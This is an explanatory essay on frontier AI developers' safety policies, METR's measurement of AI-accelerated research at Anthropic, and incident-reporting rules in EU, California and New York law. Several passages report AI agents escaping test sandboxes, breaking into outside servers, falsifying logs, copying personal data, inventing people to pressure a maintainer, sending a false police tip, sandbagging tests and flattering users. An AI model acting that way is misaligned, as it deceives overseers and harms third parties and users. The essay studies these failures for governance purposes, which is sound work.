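Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts eight developers whose policies included conditions for halting development.

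In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but the rewrite also means that reaching some of Anthropic's thresholds now triggers fewer safety measures than before.

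### Three lists of dangers

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards.

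| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels); sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
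| How a new danger gets onto the list | The same two people propose a change and the board approves it | It has to meet five criteria | The company's own process for identifying risks |

Developers' lists of capability thresholds differ in ways that are hard to explain by the facts alone. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own five months later. Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking, although its models have broken into outsiders' systems.

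All three companies also make the final decision themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's latest version, supports most of the changes but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement.

OpenAI has the clearest rule for adding dangers to a risk framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A developer cannot test for a danger it cannot measure, but requiring measurability excludes the dangers that people understand least, which are also the most likely to surprise them.

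OpenAI classes some dangers that do not meet the criteria as "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It listed five in 2025, including long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Fifteen months later, its agents escaped their sandboxes and falsified records of their actions. OpenAI had listed similar dangers but had set no threshold at which they would trigger stronger safeguards.

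### A threshold for the speed of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the hardest of the four to test. The worry is that AI could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready for it. Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost;
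- AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

"Twice as fast" means two years of normal progress in one year. This progress compounds, so if a normal year improves models by a factor of *g*, a year at double speed improves them by *g*². In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, so the factor at double speed would be 81. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power.

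The last condition matters if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose new ideas became so hard to find that progress fell to half its old speed, and AI then doubled it. Progress would be back at its old speed, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as met.

Anthropic added that clarification in July 2026, after an earlier one in April, and acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to define. Both changes have sensible reasons, but a company that rewords a threshold while its models are approaching it can move it, even unintentionally. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its models had reached an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

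### What METR measured

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and had interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

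The main evidence was a single index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for this ratio across different methods of analysis, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

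METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. This makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because the policy compares the current speed with the speed expected without much help from AI. If the old speed is 1 and the new speed is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. Other causes account for a fifth of that, or 0.18, so the speed without AI would have been 1.18. The ratio is then 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, which is below the threshold of 2. With the same 80% share, only a speed near the top of the confidence interval would reach 2, since 2.8/1.36 is about 2.1.

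This is only one way to read the policy, and the 80% is a rough judgement. But this reading suggests that the published measurements alone did not show that Anthropic had crossed the capability threshold.

Anthropic's figures had been close to the threshold since the summer. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

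METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also says Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by then, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

### What Anthropic expected

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true because one concerns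 a single model and the other where the company's research is heading.

The policy allows this because the doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it. Including expectations makes sense because measurements arrive late. Suppose research doubles in speed in January, the first model to benefit comes out in July, and the company needs two more models, three months apart, to be sure of the trend. It would confirm the change the following January, after making two years' worth of progress at the old speed. In October, Anthropic warned in its filing that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and in November it added that this had already happened.

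A forecast can give an earlier warning but is much harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, because the information could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore examine some of the measurements but have to take the forecast on trust.

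It is also unclear how much the announcement changes. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in its AI development, use AI to search those records for threats, and do ambitious research on security. It has to pause only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not matched.

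One firm requirement is an outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic based its decision on models that do not exist yet, and it does not think its newest released model crosses the threshold, so the review might not be required until a later model arrives. Anthropic has said it is still working out the implications.

### Ability and inclination

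Even a complete list of dangerous abilities would leave out much of what goes wrong, because failures depend on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do when it tries. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the police, which required only the ability to fill in a web form, and nobody would set a threshold for that ability.

The expected number of harmful acts is roughly

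number of uses × chance that the model attempts something harmful × chance that it succeeds.

A capability threshold marks the point at which a model becomes able to cause a particular harm. Models can give little help with a biological weapon until they are very capable, so watching for that change makes sense. But they may already be able to cause ordinary harms. If people use a model 100 million times a day and it does something mildly harmful once in 100,000 uses, it causes 1,000 such harms a day while staying below every threshold.

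Developers have reasons to focus on what a model can do. A model that cannot do something will not do it, whatever its inclinations, and testers can measure ability by asking a model to do its best. Inclination varies much more with the situation than ability does. For example, Mythos 5.1 behaved far worse in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises than in its ordinary tasks.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for sabotage that depends partly on how much people rely on a system and what the system can access. Under the policy, a developer is expected to argue at first that its models are not able to do serious damage. That argument gets weaker as models improve, so the developer would later also need monitoring, restricted access and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people.

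*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, points out that under the framework only a high level of hacking ability triggers safeguards against misalignment, so a model that was deceptive but poor at hacking would not trigger them.

Outside evaluators have begun to directly examine what models are inclined to do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' reasoning so that it could assess the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies.

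### Tests that understate ability

A threshold also fails if tests do not show that a model has reached it. The simplest cause is that testers do not bring out the model's full ability. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one. A model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can recognise a success will keep trying, so a test with one attempt could badly understate the danger. Anthropic thought the risk of a large error was low and began tracking such gaps.

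A model could also deliberately do badly on capability tests. METR looked for this in GPT-5 before its release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back. The review also found many cases of cheating. This evidence is useful as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

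Early policies tried to leave a margin for error. Anthropic's first policy required tests that would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. The company found it could not predict abilities well enough to set such a margin with confidence, and dropped the fixed figure in 2024. It also extended the time between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests.

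Those decisions were reasonable when progress was slower. If progress is now twice as fast, six months bring as much change as a year did then. Anthropic partly makes up for this by also analysing any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

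### The sycophancy episode

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its new framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

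The results of the standard pre-release tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the results it had. OpenAI already had researchers working on problems related to sycophancy, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

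The framework was never meant to catch flattery. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and flattery would fail several of the five criteria. The case shows that a developer can follow a forward-looking policy carefully and still learn about a harmful behaviour from its users.

OpenAI then added a release test for sycophancy, much as an antivirus company adds a signature for new malware. More broadly, it decided to let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to testers who try a model out by hand. Only those testers had noticed the problem during the release process, and they did so without a test designed for it.

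### How the developers answer

OpenAI responds to the criticism that its framework lists too few risks by saying that the framework is only one of its protections. It deals with persuasion, for instance, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. This is a fair defence, but it implies that thresholds cannot be the main protection against most failures. Google DeepMind expects to develop its framework as it identifies new risks, and it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. These early safeguards can still help if a test has underestimated the model's capabilities.

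Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists altogether because it found that tests specified in advance could miss emerging risks and that safeguards specified in advance were too rigid. Its policy now mostly calls for a strong argument that a model is safe. This argument can include evidence that nobody thought of when the policy was written, including evidence about what a model is inclined to do. The drawback is that someone has to judge whether the argument is strong enough, whereas a company cannot easily dispute the result of a fixed test.

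Anthropic's remedy is outside review, and some evidence suggests that it helps. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It found the report's own evidence inadequate because the report relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of progress. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers are already taking, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

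## AI laws that combine advance assessment with incident reporting

Developers write their own safety policies and can rewrite them, but the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make part of this work compulsory. The laws also require developers to report certain incidents to a government office. Advance assessment is meant to deal with the failures that someone has foreseen, and incident reports are meant to reveal the rest, but how much they reveal depends largely on what the law counts as an incident.

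### What developers must do in advance

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. Developers have to test these models, assess and reduce their risks, and keep them secure. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the European Commission's technology chief stresses that developers must do this before a model enters the EU market.

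A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives the details. It names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers also have to look for other risks, drawing on serious incidents and near misses.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes capability thresholds. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally report to the state every three months on any assessment of risks from using models internally. Developers still write their own frameworks, but the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own.

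New York's advance duties are nearly the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the RAISE Act into line with California's law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Both state laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. It is hard to call a kind of failure foreseeable if no one has described it, so the duties to assess risks in advance probably don't cover failures in the highest grade of novelty. The EU's Code is better in this respect because it requires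 developers to search for risks that are not on its list.

### What they must report afterwards

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
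- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without harm. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

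| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
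| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

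New York's shorter deadline was a late compromise. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's terms, a 15-day deadline that applied only to incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators insisted on 72 hours and on covering incidents reasonably believed to have happened. The difference matters because an investigation can take months. Anthropic revised its diagnosis of its own incidents after about six weeks.

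The laws differ most in what can change after an incident is reported. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict or withdraw a model. California's Department of Technology recommends updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers. The law does not require anyone to review its definition of an incident.

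New York's law is more flexible. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets the new office write rules, consider further reporting requirements and, in a yearly report starting in 2028, recommend changes to the law. Another bill in the New York State Senate would have the office review its rules on catastrophic risk every year and update them in response to incidents where necessary.

Other developers may learn little from what is reported, because both states exempt the reports from public-records laws and publish only anonymous, combined information once a year. There is good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. But a yearly summary can come too late to prevent a repeat, as it would have for the crew of TWA 514. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences a report in California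 will have.

### An intrusion that does no damage

Suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased agent can hack. The agent gets out of its test network, enters an outside company's server, looks around and leaves. Nobody can find any damage.

In California, the developer probably has nothing to report, because nobody stole the model's weights or was injured, and no catastrophe occurred. The event would qualify only if the agent deceived its developer, for example by falsifying its logs, and the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deceiving the outside company would not count. By the same reasoning, the false records that OpenAI's agents left during the Hugging Face attack might qualify, but the UK tests in which Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer might not.

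The result will be the same under New York's law from January, except that a developer with good reason to suspect such deception will have 72 hours to report it. The state's original bill would have been more likely to cover the intrusion. Its definition of a "safety incident", according to the New York State Senate's published text, included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A successful escape might well have been such evidence, even without deception.

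It is less clear whether EU law would require a report. An intrusion without damage does not seriously harm property, though it might breach fundamental rights if the agent copied personal data, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. A developer that has signed the Code might also have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, depending on how the AI Office interprets "serious". These duties would apply only if the Act covers internal tests, which lawyers dispute.

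If a developer's published framework promised isolated test environments, California could also fine the developer for breaking that promise. General laws against hacking may apply to the intrusion too. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and argued that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release.

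These definitions leave out most near misses. This is understandable, because an office that received a report for every blocked command would soon have the same problem as the security officers in Axelsson's calculation. But an agent breaking into a real company is much rarer and more informative than a blocked command, and a law could specifically list it as a reportable incident.

### The Commission's inquiries

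On 9 October 2026, the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific advisers about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations.

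Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen has said such requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Developers have had to answer these requests since August.

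Formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

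The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this covers both companies' incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

It is unclear which reading is right. The exemption is broad, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent on the live internet is in the real world, though its developer did not plan to test it there. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model already on sale. The duty to assess systemic risk is supposed to apply throughout a model's life, which makes little sense if everything before release is exempt.

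If the lawyers are right, the Act would not have applied at the stage when the most serious agent incidents of 2026 happened. The EU could still require an assessment before release, but it would depend on developers to report voluntarily what had gone wrong in their tests.

### What incident collections can show

Researchers and international bodies also collect reports of incidents without relying on a legal duty to report them. In 2023, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a monitor that searches the web for news reports of incidents and classifies them. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database focuses on autonomous agents and, according to Mawson, recorded 30 incidents between 2022 and October 2026.

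Such collections are useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen. For example, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misinterpreted a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a company that makes software for rental businesses. Anyone who gives an agent access to both a database and its backups can learn from this case, even if such cases are rare.

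Incident databases are much less useful for measuring how often failures happen. The Vienna database lists 30 incidents, while the registry of Kumar and colleagues lists 487 for roughly the same years, partly because it includes weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report of far more incidents, most with no known real-world harm.

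Even one developer's disclosures are hard to count. Mawson reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. A collection could record these as one incident or as 53. The OECD's monitor lists single events, such as the PocketOS deletion, alongside *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry that seems to describe a general trend. The AI Incident Database, an older public collection, accepts incidents under a growing set of rules, so a rise in its total may partly reflect changes in those rules.

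Under-reporting is probably the largest problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent publications and three from one of OpenAI's. The difference may reflect what the companies publish more than how their agents behave. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Incidents inside companies are especially likely to be missing. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, which analyses the AI Incident Database, only 2% of incidents happened before a system's release.

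Two overlapping lists can give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. If they contain *a* and *b* incidents, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab*/*m*.

If 25 of the 30 incidents in the Vienna database also appeared in the registry, the registry would include 83% of that separate sample. If it included the same share of all incidents, its 487 incidents would imply a total of about 584 (487 × 30/25). The method assumes that the lists are independent, but both rely on public information. Incidents that companies keep secret are missing from both, so the true total could be far higher.

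None of these collections records how often agents worked without trouble. If recorded incidents double in a year while the use of agents grows fivefold, the rate per use has fallen by 60%, but the collection shows only the doubling. A developer could calculate the rate from its own records, as Anthropic's search of its test runs showed. The quarterly reports in California and New York could include such figures, although neither state's law requires it.

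### Reporting systems in nine industries

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied US incident reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven points, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether near misses count, and what happens after a report is made.

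Wei and Heim find that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, and suggest that governments may need separate systems. People who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer a mistake, which is why NASA, rather than the FAA, collects pilots' reports. The AI laws mostly combine the two purposes. The EU's AI Office both receives reports and investigates developers, and New York's office has to consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue for fines.

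That may be acceptable for the most serious incidents, where the public has a strong interest in holding companies responsible, but it is a poor way to collect reports of near misses, which developers can easily keep to themselves. A separate, confidential system for near misses would fill this gap, and the three laws don't prevent a government from creating one.

Wei and Heim also found that mature industries collect reports from many sources. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. One study they cite estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in its database and added details to another 7% that also had other sources. For pesticides, the sources include farm workers, doctors and poison control centres.

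This applies well to agents, because a developer may have the logs while only the victim knows about the damage. California and New York both let members of the public report incidents, and SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers. But a victim may not know that an agent was responsible, or even that anyone broke in, as with two of the organisations that Claude models attacked.

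The study describes common practice in industries with established reporting systems. It does not measure which designs prevent the most accidents, so its recommendations are sensible but untested starting points. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems besides independent databases, which suggests that public collections of AI incidents will not be enough by themselves.

### Anticipation and resilience

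Some scholars doubt that governments should put much effort into predicting failures. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which distinguishes anticipation (preventing predicted dangers) from resilience (coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them). He argued that most predicted dangers never materialise, so preparing for each of them uses up money and attention needed for those nobody predicted. He also argued that blocking a new technology until someone proves it safe loses any safety it would have brought.

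Suppose a developer can imagine 100 kinds of failure and could prevent each for $1 million. Only five would ever happen, and each would cost $10 million before the developer noticed and fixed it. Preventing all 100 would cost $100 million, while waiting would cost $50 million, so waiting is better.

If one of the five failures cost $1 billion, waiting would cost $1.04 billion. If all five were cheap but hard to notice, and each happened 12 times before anyone fixed it, waiting would cost $600 million. Trial and error therefore works well only if early failures are survivable and easy to notice.

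Wildavsky assumed that most errors are small enough to recover from and obvious enough to learn from. He accepted anticipation where people could predict a danger well and knew how to prevent it. By that standard, it is easy to justify cutting off internet access during hacking tests, but harder to justify preparing for a kind of failure that no one has described.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Before a company gives an agent important work, the agent will have to perform well on less important work, where its faults should show up. They therefore assume that early failures will be survivable and visible, because people will limit what AI controls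 and watch how it performs. They favour resilience but also want governments to monitor how AI is used and how it fails.

The events of 2026 support one half of this premise better than the other. The break-ins by Claude models and the Hugging Face attack were survivable, and developers learned a lot from them. But they were not reliably visible. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. They also happened in tests, before any customer had decided how far to trust the agents, so slow adoption offered no protection.

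In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of evidence for regulation sounds neutral but favours inaction. This is because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose, some harms are harder to measure than others, and dangers without a precedent have no record. Tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. The argument applies even if early failures are not catastrophic, as long as people will often miss them unless the law requires someone to look for them.

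One proposal is to start with rules that produce information, such as model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. Such rules are easier to justify under uncertainty than a ban, because they are useful even if the danger turns out to be small. But they take time to work, so they offer little protection if the first failure of some kind is irreparable.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues make a similar recommendation in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They want policy both to follow evidence and to generate it, by encouraging evaluation before release, requiring more transparency, monitoring harm after release and protecting independent researchers. They start from a more moderate premise: governments will have time to act on what they learn, but the evidence will not appear by itself. Narayanan is a co-author, so people who disagree about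 how dangerous AI will become can still agree on this kind of law.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act follow this approach in part, because they mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks without prohibiting particular models. Their definition of an incident fits the approach less well, because developers would have to report a disaster to the state but usually not a harmless break-in that might have been an early sign of one.
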